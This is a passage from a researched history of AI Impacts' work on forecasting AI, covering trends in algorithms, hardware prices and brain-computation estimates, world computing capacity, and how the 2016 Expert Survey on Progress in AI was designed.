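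Another argument for a sudden jump is that humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees after a short period of separate evolution. AI Impacts replied that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, and that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than individual intelligence. A developer who aimed directly at such abilities might pass through the intermediate stages that evolution skipped. AI Impacts considered the question open and listed evidence that would change its mind about most of the arguments.

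### Checking the claim against AI itself

Filan asked Grace in 2021 why she compared AI with every other technology when most people in the field studied AI. She replied that the right evidence depends on the claim. Someone who says AI will move fast because it is already moving fast should look at AI. If the claim is that AI will probably make a huge jump, it is natural to check whether things in general make huge jumps, and then whether AI differs from them. There are also far more other technologies to study than histories of AI.

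Only two of the 38 trends were about AI. The rating of the best chess program rose so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point about four years ahead of trend stands out on the graph. In 2012 a program called AlexNet won a photograph-labelling contest by a wide margin and helped start the boom in neural networks, but Grace put it only a few years ahead of its trend. That estimate is weak because the trend covered only two years. AI Impacts had also heard that AlphaZero, which learned several board games with one system, was a discontinuity, but it had not investigated the claim.

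AI Impacts also estimated how long machines took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. Filan quoted its figures of 21 years for the video game StarCraft, about 30 each for chess and Go, and 38 for draughts. Image recognition took only about three years, but Grace thought that figure very uncertain, partly because human scores depend on how bored people get looking at the pictures. These cases count against the idea that AI always passes quickly through the human range, but most of them are games, and all of them predate general-purpose language models.

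AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, which makes them harder to find in a fast-moving field. Explosives were improving by 0.115% a year, so a ten-year jump required an improvement of only 1.2%. In a field that improves by 50% a year, a ten-year jump requires a 58-fold improvement at once. An AI system five years ahead of such a trend would be nearly eight times better than expected, but AI Impacts would not have counted it as a discontinuity.

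## Measuring algorithms, hardware prices and the brain

AI Impacts studied past technologies to judge how abruptly human-level AI might arrive, and measured trends in software and hardware to estimate when. Grace had begun the work on software with her 2013 report for MIRI on algorithmic progress, which means getting better performance from the same amount of hardware.

### Software in six areas

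| Area | Rate of progress | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year in contests | Nearly all, as the hardware hardly changed |
| Game playing | Chess: about 50 rating points a year. Go: about one stone of handicap a year | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
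| Operations research, such as production planning | Some programs doubled in speed each year | All, in tests on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Programs also perform better because computers get faster, so Grace had to separate the two causes. The cleanest way is to run old and new programs on the same machine. A contest for satisfiability programs used identical computers in 2007 and 2009 and somewhat newer ones in 2011. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems from consecutive contests. After two years the problems took 35% less time on average, or 19% less per year, which is more than the 5–15% in her summary. The new times ranged from a tiny fraction of the old ones to almost the same, and they tended to fall most for the slowest problems.

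The evidence from operations research was similar. Robert Bixby, an optimisation researcher, reported tests of successive versions of the program CPLEX on 1,852 practical problems, apparently all on one machine.

For chess, Grace mostly had to estimate the contribution of hardware and subtract it. A rule of thumb on chess programmers' forums was that doubling a processor's speed added 60 rating points. If speeds doubled every two years, hardware would explain 30 of the 50 points that programs gained each year, and software the other 20. But estimates varied a lot, and one older figure implied that programmers had contributed almost nothing between 1978 and 1989, which Grace found implausible. For factoring, she could not separate the contributions of hardware and software, because people had also used about ten thousand times as much computing time on the later records.

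She estimated that, overall, software had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware. This range fits chess, Go and the physics simulations, where the split was least certain, better than it fits the controlled tests. AI Impacts later estimated that the computing power a dollar buys had grown tenfold every four years, or about 78% a year. Compared with that growth on a logarithmic scale, the gains from software were a little over a third as large for the satisfiability programs and about 120% as large for the programs that doubled in speed each year. Bixby's type of problem may not be typical, because it had attracted attention for its fast progress.

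Even a rough ratio is useful for forecasting, because if software contributes anything like this much in AI, forecasts that extrapolate hardware prices alone will put the arrival of AI too late. AI Impacts republished the findings in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), but said it had not recently examined the subject carefully itself and warned that machine learning had progressed faster since 2013.

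### The data that MIRI passed on

MIRI had also collected data on hardware. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber set out to correct the impression that every information technology improves exponentially. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, although processor clock speeds had stopped doing so in 2004. Manufacturers used to quadruple the capacity of a new memory chip every three years, but between 2006 and 2010 they only doubled it. Hard drive prices had been falling for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011, and had been fairly flat since.

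The other study covered how much computing power the world had and who had it. MIRI wanted to know, for instance, how quickly a government could expand its capacity to build advanced AI, or restrict other people's. Vipul Naik began contract work for MIRI in January 2014, as he records in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*, and the next month MIRI summarised his notes in *The world's distribution of computation (initial findings)*. General-purpose computers had done 40% of the world's computation in 1986 but only 3% in 2007, because computing on specialised chips had grown much faster. Such chips are hard to repurpose, so most of the world's capacity would have been little help to someone who suddenly wanted to run an AI.

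Naik (2014) also guessed that all the world's computers, running at full capacity, could together perform between 10^22 and 10^24 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), a measure of how fast a computer does arithmetic. MIRI called the work a "quick and dirty" starting point for others. AI Impacts used the first study's data in its work on prices and disputed Naik's guess in its work on capacity.

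### What computing cost

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four long series of prices, from the economist William Nordhaus, from Sandberg and Bostrom, from Rieber and Muehlhauser, and from a table on Wikipedia. All four suggested that the computing power a dollar could buy had grown tenfold every 3.5 to 4 years in recent decades. Growth since the 1940s had been slower overall, at tenfold every five to eight years depending on the measure.

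The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Nordhaus's series and Rieber and Muehlhauser's both drew on data by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and only two of the series went beyond 2002. One of those two was the Wikipedia table, which AI Impacts called dubious after trying for half an hour to confirm its latest figure and failing.

In April, Grace (2015) combined the price trend with published estimates of how much computing the brain does. She estimated that one FLOPS then cost about $10^-13 an hour, and asked when as much computing as the brain does would cost $100 an hour, a wage for well-paid work. Sandberg and Bostrom's three estimates are for simulating a brain in increasing detail.

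| Estimate of the brain | FLOPS | Cost per hour in 2015 | Reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | About 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | About 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing of neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry of cells | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

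Grace described the result as a "half-century long haze". Computing prices add little to this uncertainty, since a tenfold error in them moves each date by only four years. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about the brain, so she hoped to add an estimate made by a different method.

### Counting signals instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts based its own estimate on traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how fast a computer moves information around. The computer generates a large random network of points joined by links, called edges, then searches outwards from a starting point. Its score is the number of edges it follows each second. Supercomputer specialists had introduced the test because the usual benchmarks measured arithmetic, while computers working on many large problems spend most of their time waiting for data.

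*Brain performance in TEPS*, which AI Impacts published in May 2015, gives several reasons for preferring this measure of communication. As a computer gets bigger, the number of connections it needs grows faster than the number of processors, so communication increasingly limits what it can do. The brain is very large by this standard, and AI Impacts estimated that it uses at least 10% of its energy on communication. Communication in the brain is also easier to count than arithmetic, because neurons send most of their long-distance messages as electrical pulses called spikes, whereas nobody knows which events in a brain correspond to a computer's arithmetic operations. AI Impacts also expected custom-built chips to speed up arithmetic more than communication, so a forecast based on communication would be less likely to predict too late a date.

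A brain cannot run the benchmark, but it is itself a network, with neurons as points and synapses, the junctions between neurons, as links. AI Impacts therefore multiplied the number of synapses by how often each one carries a spike:

- The brain has between 1.8 × 10^14 and 3.2 × 10^14 synapses.
- An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second. AI Impacts assumed that an average synapse carries spikes at the same rate, because it had no direct measurement.
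- The product is between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, or 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS (a GTEPS is a billion TEPS).

The top of the range is about 36 times the bottom, and uncertainty about the firing rate accounts for a factor of 20. AI Impacts separately estimated, from the energy the cortex consumes, that the rate there is about 0.16 spikes a second. If that rate holds for the whole brain, the true figure is near the bottom of the range, between about 29,000 and 51,000 GTEPS.

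The calculation leaves out all communication inside neurons, so a detailed simulation might need more. The benchmark's networks also have about 32 links per point, while a neuron has several thousand. AI Impacts did not test whether this matters, but thought it made little difference because the time a search takes depends mainly on the total number of links.

### From the brain to an hourly wage

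To estimate the price of TEPS, AI Impacts looked up the eight computers with the highest TEPS scores and found purchase prices for five. *The cost of TEPS* bases its estimate on Sequoia, an American government supercomputer that then held the record of 23,751 GTEPS. Sequoia cost about $250 million, or $5,704 an hour over five years, and cheap electricity would add $395 an hour. Dividing the total of $6,098 by 23,751 gives about $0.26 per GTEPS-hour.

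The unadjusted figures for the five machines ranged from $0.09 to $4.75. Much of the difference arose because some had used only a fraction of their processors in the test (6% for China's Tianhe-2). After correcting for this, AI Impacts put three of the four machines other than Sequoia at $0.30 to $1.13. The fourth, Mira, still looked cheaper than Sequoia, but its price was a projection from an unknown source. As a check, AI Impacts calculated the figure for an iPad 3, which was also $0.26.

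The rest is a short calculation. The brain's performance at that price would cost:

- 18,000 GTEPS × $0.26 = about $4,700 an hour at the low end
- 640,000 GTEPS × $0.26 = about $170,000 an hour at the high end

The price must fall by a factor of 47 at the low end or 1,700 at the high end to reach $100 an hour. If it falls tenfold every four years, this takes 6.7 years (4 × log10(47)) or 12.9 years (4 × log10(1,700)). Hardware would then match a brain for $100 an hour between 2022 and 2028. AI Impacts gave the range as seven to thirteen years in one place and seven to fourteen in another. Grace (2015) used the longer range in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* and concluded that human-level hardware was probably coming soon if it had not already arrived.

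The forecast's weakest number is the rate at which the price of communication falls. The benchmark dated only from 2010, and its early records had risen too fast to reflect real progress, partly because people were testing existing machines for the first time. AI Impacts therefore used the price trend for arithmetic instead, on the grounds that the top eight computers all managed about one or two GTEPS per trillion FLOPS. But comparing machines at one moment cannot show that the ratio stays constant over time. One reason for measuring TEPS was that computers' arithmetic had been improving faster than their ability to move data. If that continued, communication would get cheaper more slowly than arithmetic, and the forecast would be too early.

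The arithmetic trend soon looked less reliable. In *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, AI Impacts examined graphics processors (GPUs), which by 2017 were the cheapest source of arithmetic. Their performance per dollar was improving only tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Grace (2017) explained that errors of a factor of a thousand are tolerable in charts covering many decades but would hide several years of recent progress. Both of her sources, manufacturers' theoretical figures and scores from the testing company Passmark, showed a slowdown. AI Impacts warned that its researchers had looked for mistakes mainly when a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining errors probably favoured results they found plausible.

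The table applies different rates to the same 2015 costs. The second row uses an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, a rate of tenfold every 5.8 years.

| Price falls tenfold every | Low brain estimate reaches $100 an hour | High brain estimate reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
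| 4 years (AI Impacts, 2015) | 2022 | 2028 |
| 5.8 years (Epoch AI, 2023–2025) | 2025 | 2034 |
| 10 years (AI Impacts, 2017) | 2032 | 2047 |
| 16 years (AI Impacts, 2017) | 2042 | 2067 |

The original forecast put the earliest and latest dates about six years apart, which was much too precise. The slower rates found in 2017 seem not to have lasted, at least for AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 was at its 2016 launch, which is also close to a tenfold improvement every six years.

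### How much computing power the world had

In February 2016 AI Impacts published *Global computing capacity*, which starts from Naik's guess and rejects it on economic grounds. The cheapest hardware cost about $3 per billion FLOPS and lasted perhaps three years, so each billion FLOPS cost about $1 a year. At that rate, maintaining even 10^22 FLOPS would have cost $10 trillion a year, about 13% of world output.

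AI Impacts instead started from world spending on hardware, which was estimated at between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion for 2015. At $3 per billion FLOPS, this would have bought between 10^20 and 5 × 10^20 FLOPS, and three years of such spending would have bought about three times as much. AI Impacts suspected that the three-year total was too high, since buyers do not always get the cheapest hardware and had probably spent less in earlier years. But it could not set its estimate much lower, because the researchers Martin Hilbert and Priscila López had put capacity in 2007 at about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second. AI Impacts settled on 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPS.

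The page then compares this total with human brains. If a brain runs at 10^18 FLOPS, the median published estimate, all the world's computers could have run only 200 to 1,500 minds. At the lowest estimate, they could have run up to 50 million, still less than 1% of the human population. So in 2015, even someone with the right software and every computer on Earth could not have added many minds to the world's workforce, unless the software was more efficient than the brain.

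The total implied that capacity had grown by no more than 25% a year since 2007, compared with 61% a year for general-purpose computers in the two decades before. This surprised AI Impacts, which could not explain it. The page now opens with a notice that it is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015.

AI Impacts replaced it with *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), which covers only GPUs and Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Its best guess was about 4 × 10^21 FLOPS, with a range from 1.4 × 10^21 to 7.8 × 10^21. In December 2024 the project added that the figures probably describe the chips' maximum performance rather than typical performance.

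### Whether enough hardware is enough

A computer as powerful as a brain does nothing useful without the right program. In April 2015, Grace described two extremes. The brain might use simple methods that someone would soon find once the hardware was affordable, or it might rely on algorithms so hard to discover that no realistic amount of hardware could make up for not having them. She thought the truth probably lay in between, and that human-level AI was therefore unusually likely to arrive around the time hardware matched the brain, though she did not predict that it would. AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the importance of hardware in its 2016 survey.

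By the same reasoning, if brain-sized hardware has been cheap for years and human-level AI has not followed, hardware was not the main obstacle. In *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that such hardware already existed at the cost of a human worker, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would arrive later. It took the 30% chance as some evidence against hardware being so important.

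Estimates of the brain's computing power differ too much for anyone to say with confidence that hardware has passed the threshold. *Costs of human-level hardware* estimates that hardware matching one brain's arithmetic would cost between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour in 2015 prices. The TEPS range is far narrower, mainly because it covers uncertainty about two inputs but not about whether counting spikes is the right method. AI Impacts made this point in 2017, when it converted the range into 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOPS.

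Later work by Joseph Carlsmith supports the lower and middle estimates. In Open Philanthropy's *New report on how much computational power it takes*, he gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain's abilities requires more than 10^21 FLOPS. For the full report, he consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. His figure makes Sandberg and Bostrom's two highest estimates unlikely as requirements for AI, although they may be right about what a detailed simulation would take. Carlsmith stressed that he was not a neuroscientist and that the science was far from settled.

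He also noted that creating such a system may be much harder than running it. The comparison with an hourly wage counts only the cost of running an AI that already exists. Developers now make AI by training, which adjusts a program over an enormous number of calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 language model, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A computer at the low end of AI Impacts' range, 10^16 FLOPS, would need about 1,600 years to do that many. A developer pays for training once and can then run many copies, so the cost doesn't make each copy uncompetitive with a human worker. But it can delay the first copy until long after hardware comparable to a brain costs $100 an hour.

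### Measurement since AI Impacts

Epoch AI now does most of this research. Its study *Trends in GPU price-performance* compared its results with AI Impacts' earlier ones, and AI Impacts used Epoch AI's price data for its 2023 estimate of world computing capacity.

Epoch AI estimates capacity by counting chips. In January 2026 it released a database of chip sales drawn from financial reports and analysts' estimates. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the chips' total computing capacity was more than 15 million times that of an H100, an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second at the precision usual in AI. That is about 1.5 × 10^22 operations a second, so AI chips alone have passed the low end of what Naik guessed for all the world's computers in 2014. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the capacity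 added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Counting chips avoids assuming that everyone buys the cheapest hardware, which would be badly wrong today. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025. Part of that gap is because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes a large profit margin.

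These prices also show roughly how close hardware is to AI Impacts' threshold. In 2017 the project calculated that hardware would compete with a $100-an-hour human once a dollar bought between 0.4 × 10^10 and 13 × 10^10 FLOPS. At the end of 2025 a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10^10 sixteen-bit operations a second, near the top of that range. But this figure is the chips' theoretical maximum, and it leaves out the cost of electricity and the rest of the computer. It also measures only arithmetic, while Epoch AI notes that real performance depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. AI Impacts had chosen TEPS for this reason, but nobody seems to have updated the TEPS estimate with current machines.

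Academics and AI companies have taken up the study of algorithms. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, list Grace's report among the earlier studies of particular algorithms. They considered such evidence too fragmented to show how fast algorithms improve in general, so they reviewed 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers for a broader picture. OpenAI has measured progress in machine learning by tracking how much computation it takes to train a system to a fixed level of performance. This avoids the problem Grace had with percentage accuracy, where a one-point gain can be worth far more at 90% than at 30%.

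Other researchers track the price of using a language model at a fixed level of ability, which falls when either software or hardware improves. Epoch AI has found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds slower declines than earlier studies, partly because it prices whole benchmark tests rather than individual tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. Recent models often write many more tokens before answering, so an answer can cost more even if the price per token falls.

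## How the 2016 expert survey was designed

In 2016 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when they expected human-level AI and how much of their progress they attributed to cheaper computers, which it could not learn from measurements of hardware and software. Grace and Salvatier ran the survey, called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, with three researchers from Oxford and Yale. They took two of its main questions from people at FHI, one from Müller and Bostrom's poll and the other from Hanson.

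### The surveys AI Impacts collected

In January 2015, the month its blog opened, AI Impacts published a page covering every survey it knew of on the arrival of human-level AI. It counted twelve, treating Müller and Bostrom's four groups as separate surveys and including an informal poll by Hanson. The table shows the rest.

| Survey | People who answered | What they had to predict |
|---|---|---|
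| Michie, 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | A "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 contributors to reports on new technologies | Machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 people at a Dartmouth conference | Machines that simulate learning and all other aspects of human intelligence |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 people online | AI that surpasses "human-level intelligence" |
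| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | A machine that passes the Turing test |
| FHI, 2011 | 35 people at FHI's conference | "Human-level machine intelligence" |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 37 interviewees, about half in AGI | AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | A machine able to do "most human professions" no worse than a typical person |

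Seven of the twelve surveys asked for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing, and their median answers ranged from 2035 to 2050. Bainbridge, Klein and the AI@50 organisers asked for a prediction without specifying a probability, and AI Impacts could not tell whether people had given their 50% year or something else. The AI@50 question is especially hard to compare with the others because, in Müller and Bostrom's reproduction, it asked for the earliest time that machines would have human-level abilities. Even so, 41% of the audience chose more than fifty years and 41% chose "never".

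AI Impacts thought the participants in earlier surveys knew a good deal about AI but were probably too optimistic, because several surveys had drawn heavily on people who were trying to build AGI or were enthusiastic about it. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 72 of the 170 responses came from two AGI conferences. That group's median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, the same as the combined median, while the medians for the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. Participants in some other surveys may have known too little about AI, since few of Bainbridge's technologists worked on it and Klein had described his 888 respondents only as "friends".

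In his 2016 study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found only one sample that consisted mainly of AI scientists, was not dominated by AGI enthusiasts, and was selected by an objective rule. It was Müller and Bostrom's list of the 100 most-cited authors, of whom 29 replied. AI Impacts' original table has the wrong figures for this group, including a 50% date of 2040 instead of the 2050 that Müller and Bostrom report. Someone apparently copied the medians for all four groups combined into the row for the top 100.

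The definitions varied as much as the samples. An AI that met Kruel's description might be unable to drive a car or look after a child. The choice of benchmark also affected the forecasts. The 21 people surveyed by the AGI-09 organisers gave a median of 2030 for a machine that could pass a third-grade exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-level research.

### Why Grace wanted another survey

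Grace did not expect a better survey to reveal when AI would arrive. According to 80,000 Hours, she thinks people should treat experts' guesses about this as only weak evidence. But she had several other uses for a better survey.

One aim of the survey was to resolve a conflict in the existing data. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (January 2015), Grace noted that researchers who gave a date for human-level AI put it thirty or forty years away, while the answers to Hanson's informal poll implied that it would take centuries. She wanted to know whether the difference came from the questions or from who answered them. She and Muehlhauser had already written about how to run a larger version of Hanson's poll, so part of the plan for the survey goes back to her work with MIRI.

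Grace also wanted predictions about nearer events, which would come early enough for someone to check them. On 30 March 2016, she asked the blog's readers for concrete tasks that AI could not yet do but might manage before it surpassed people at everything (Grace, 2016). Beating a top Go player in a five-game match had been a good example "until recently", when DeepMind's AlphaGo did it.

The opinions were also interesting in themselves. While the survey was under way, Grace (2016), in *Metasurvey*, invited readers to guess the median answers. Readers could then tell whether the results ought to surprise them, and Grace could learn whether surveys like this one change anyone's mind. Philosophers had done badly at guessing their colleagues' views in a similar exercise, and she wanted to know whether people who think about the future of AI were equally wrong about the views of AI researchers.

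*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reported the results, adds that governments need forecasts to adapt their policies. It also addresses the objection that experts may be unable to foresee progress in AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and scientific breakthroughs look even harder to predict than elections. Grace and colleagues replied that long-run progress in many technologies has been regular, even though single breakthroughs are not, and that an average of many forecasts is usually much better than one person's. As evidence of regular progress within AI, they cited Grace's 2013 MIRI report on algorithms. This is a reasonable case for asking experts, but it supports forecasts of steady trends better than forecasts of human-level AI, for which nobody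 had a trend to extend.

### A stricter definition of human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom had avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" because they found that it put some experts off, and terms such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" because these would associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. Instead, they described what the machine could do and gave it a new name, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). One expert still objected that he or she could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later regretted leaving "most professions" vague, since it could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people have.

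Grace and colleagues looked at all the earlier surveys of AI experts and based their definition on this one, but made it much more demanding. They defined HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* also instructs respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people would adopt. A machine that could do everything a nurse does would therefore count even if no hospital bought it.

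AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that the change was made partly out of worry that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly modest machine. Grace had already criticized the usual term, "human-level", in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (February 2015). She pointed out that people used it both for a machine that matches human thinking at any cost and for one that does so as cheaply as a human. The first might arrive years before the second and matter much less to the economy. She added that an AI with every human skill would already be far better than people at many of them.

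The 2016 wording addresses both complaints. "More cheaply" specifies the cost, and "every task better" describes a machine that is superhuman at every task. Grace led the survey, so her post probably influenced the definition, but this is an inference, since the paper does not cite the post or explain where the cost condition came from.

The stricter wording made the question clearer but harder to compare with earlier ones. Any machine that satisfies the 2016 definition also satisfies Müller and Bostrom's, but a machine that did most office jobs as well as an average employee but cost twice as much would satisfy only theirs. Later predicted dates in the 2016 survey could therefore reflect the new definition rather than a change of opinion. Müller and Bostrom had hoped someone would repeat their exact questionnaire to see how views changed, and this survey could not do that.

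Their other questions changed less. They had asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. Grace and her colleagues kept both periods but asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". Both teams also asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

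The 2016 survey had a second endpoint, full automation of labor, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. People who received this version began by giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, gave a date for it, and finally gave a date for all occupations. If jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every job, so a consistent person would never put HLMI earlier than full automation.

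### Hanson's question about progress so far

Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he returned to a conference of specialists in probability and AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level abilities in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few others who had been in the field that long roughly agreed, and he kept asking experts he met the same question.

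The answers lead to a date by simple arithmetic. Suppose a subfield has covered a fraction f of the distance in t years. Its speed is f/t, the remaining distance is 1 − f, and at the same speed the rest will take t(1 − f)/f years:

- 10% in 20 years leaves 20 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 180 years.
- 5% in 20 years leaves 20 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 380 years.
- 20% in 20 years leaves 20 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 80 years.

AI Impacts' original page gives 200 years for the first case because it counts from the start of the twenty years rather than the end. The result is very sensitive to small changes when the fraction is low. The quantity is so vague that someone could easily hesitate between 5% and 10%, which give estimates of about 400 and 200 years.

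Hanson's method takes an outside view because it extends a past rate of progress instead of asking experts for a date. AI Impacts liked it partly for this reason and partly because researchers know more about the history of their own subfield than about the future of AI as a whole. But experts may find it difficult to express the progress they have seen as a fraction of an unknown distance.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers by subfield. They range from less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand to 20% for language processing, and two experts thought that constraint-satisfaction programs had already reached or passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it two decades before, because they might otherwise define their field by whatever had since gone well. AI Impacts' *Surveys on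 fractional progress towards HLAI* later calculated a median date of 2392 from his answers, which matches a rate of 5% every twenty years counted from 2012.

The calculation assumes a constant speed, but the evidence for that weakened as Hanson kept asking experts. By the end of 2014, only one, who worked on robotic grasping, had reported acceleration. By July 2016, three more had reported it, in data analysis, language and robotics, and all three said it had happened within the previous five years. AI Impacts' summary still mentions only one of the four.

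Grace had listed several explanations for the conflict between the answers Hanson collected and the usual surveys. His sample was small, and his informal questioning might have drawn people towards his own opinion. People who give a date directly might be too optimistic, as people often are about their own projects. They might also have good reason to expect faster progress, or think that a few fast-moving subfields would be enough to produce human-level AI.

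The 2016 survey put both kinds of question to people from the same population, so that differences between samples could not explain a conflict between the answers. But it also changed Hanson's question, asking about progress since the respondent had started in the subfield instead of over the past twenty years. It also asked which half of that time had seen faster progress. The median respondent had worked in the subfield for six years. If a respondent saw 10% of the needed progress in six years, the rest would take only another 54 years at the same rate, and those six years fell in the period when Hanson's later experts had noticed acceleration. If the new answers implied earlier dates than Hanson's, the cause could be the larger sample or the more recent period.

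### Asking for years or for probabilities

A respondent could in principle draw their forecast as a curve showing the probability of HLMI by each future year. A questionnaire has room for only a few points on that curve, and researchers can ask for them in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years framing, they give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone who answers "40 years" for a 50% chance in the first framing should answer "50%" for 40 years in the second.

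FHI's surveys of 2011 and 2012–13 had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting often use fixed years. Grace and her colleagues tested their questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers usually gave later forecasts when asked about fixed years. The researchers found no clear guidance in the literature on which framing is more accurate, so they gave each to half of the respondents.

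Randomising was an improvement on the earlier surveys, which could not have detected such an effect. The paper gives the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50, but the questionnaire has 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 for occupations and tasks. According to AI Impacts, the 40 was a typing error for 50.

### The questionnaire

Grace, Salvatier and their colleagues developed the questions by interviewing machine learning researchers. Readers of the blog also sent private comments. Grace had meant to describe the methods publicly first so that people could criticise them, but the team decided to start sending the survey out sooner.

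The full set of questions would have taken far longer than the planned 12 minutes, so each person received a random selection. The pages carry labels from "1 of 7" to "7 of 7", and several different pages share a label, which suggests that respondents followed this path:

| Step | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | When HLMI will exist, or when machines could do particular jobs and then all jobs |
| 2 | The chance of an intelligence explosion |
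| 3 | The long-run effects of HLMI on humanity |
| 4 | What drives progress in AI, how far the person's subfield has come, or why people disagree about AI |
| 5 | When AI will be able to do four specific tasks, out of 32 |
| 6 | The importance of an argument about AI risk, or the priority of safety research |
| 7 | The person's background |

The numbers of answers fit this reading. In step 4, for example, each person asked about the causes of progress received three of five questions. Those questions drew 333 answers, so about 111 people saw them, a little under a third of all respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, random variants let researchers check whether opinions hold up under different wordings, while still allowing conclusions about the whole group. The variants also reduce the sample for each question, and as few as 24 people gave dates for some of the 32 tasks.

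The tasks included folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set, winning the World Series of Poker and writing a bestselling novel. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year of choosing to. This test is more practical than HLMI, and respondents did not have to guess whether anyone would choose to build a laundry-folding robot.

The question about hardware follows from the project's work on computing prices. Respondents had to estimate how much less progress AI would have made if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of only 5 over the past decade, instead of 20. A 20-fold fall in ten years is equivalent to a tenfold fall every 7.7 years. In 2015, AI Impacts had estimated a tenfold fall every four years, or more than 300-fold in a decade. The questionnaire gives no source for the 20-fold figure, which lies between that estimate and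 the slower rates that AI Impacts found in 2017. Similar questions asked what would have happened with half as many researchers, half the funding, half the effort on training data or half the progress in algorithms.

### The sample and the invitation

The team wrote to everyone who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then called NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of the 1,634 authors they contacted, 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016.

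This selection rule removed the worst faults of the earlier samples, because nobody could enter by being interested in AGI or by knowing the organisers. The blog Slate Star Codex judged the sample a fairly good cross-section of mainstream opinion, unlike Müller and Bostrom's, which included many conference-goers from the AGI movement. But people who publish at these conferences represent machine learning better than AI as a whole, as a later version of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* acknowledges. Some of them were not AI researchers, so the questionnaire included a question about this.

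The invitation email did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong opinions about the future of AI would not be more likely to open it. The consent page did give the subject as progress in AI, so people who found that dull or silly could leave at once, but it did not mention human-level machines or AI risk, the parts most likely to attract enthusiasts. People could also have learned the subject from Grace, who was blogging about the survey and published a copy of it while about a thousand people were still waiting for their invitations.

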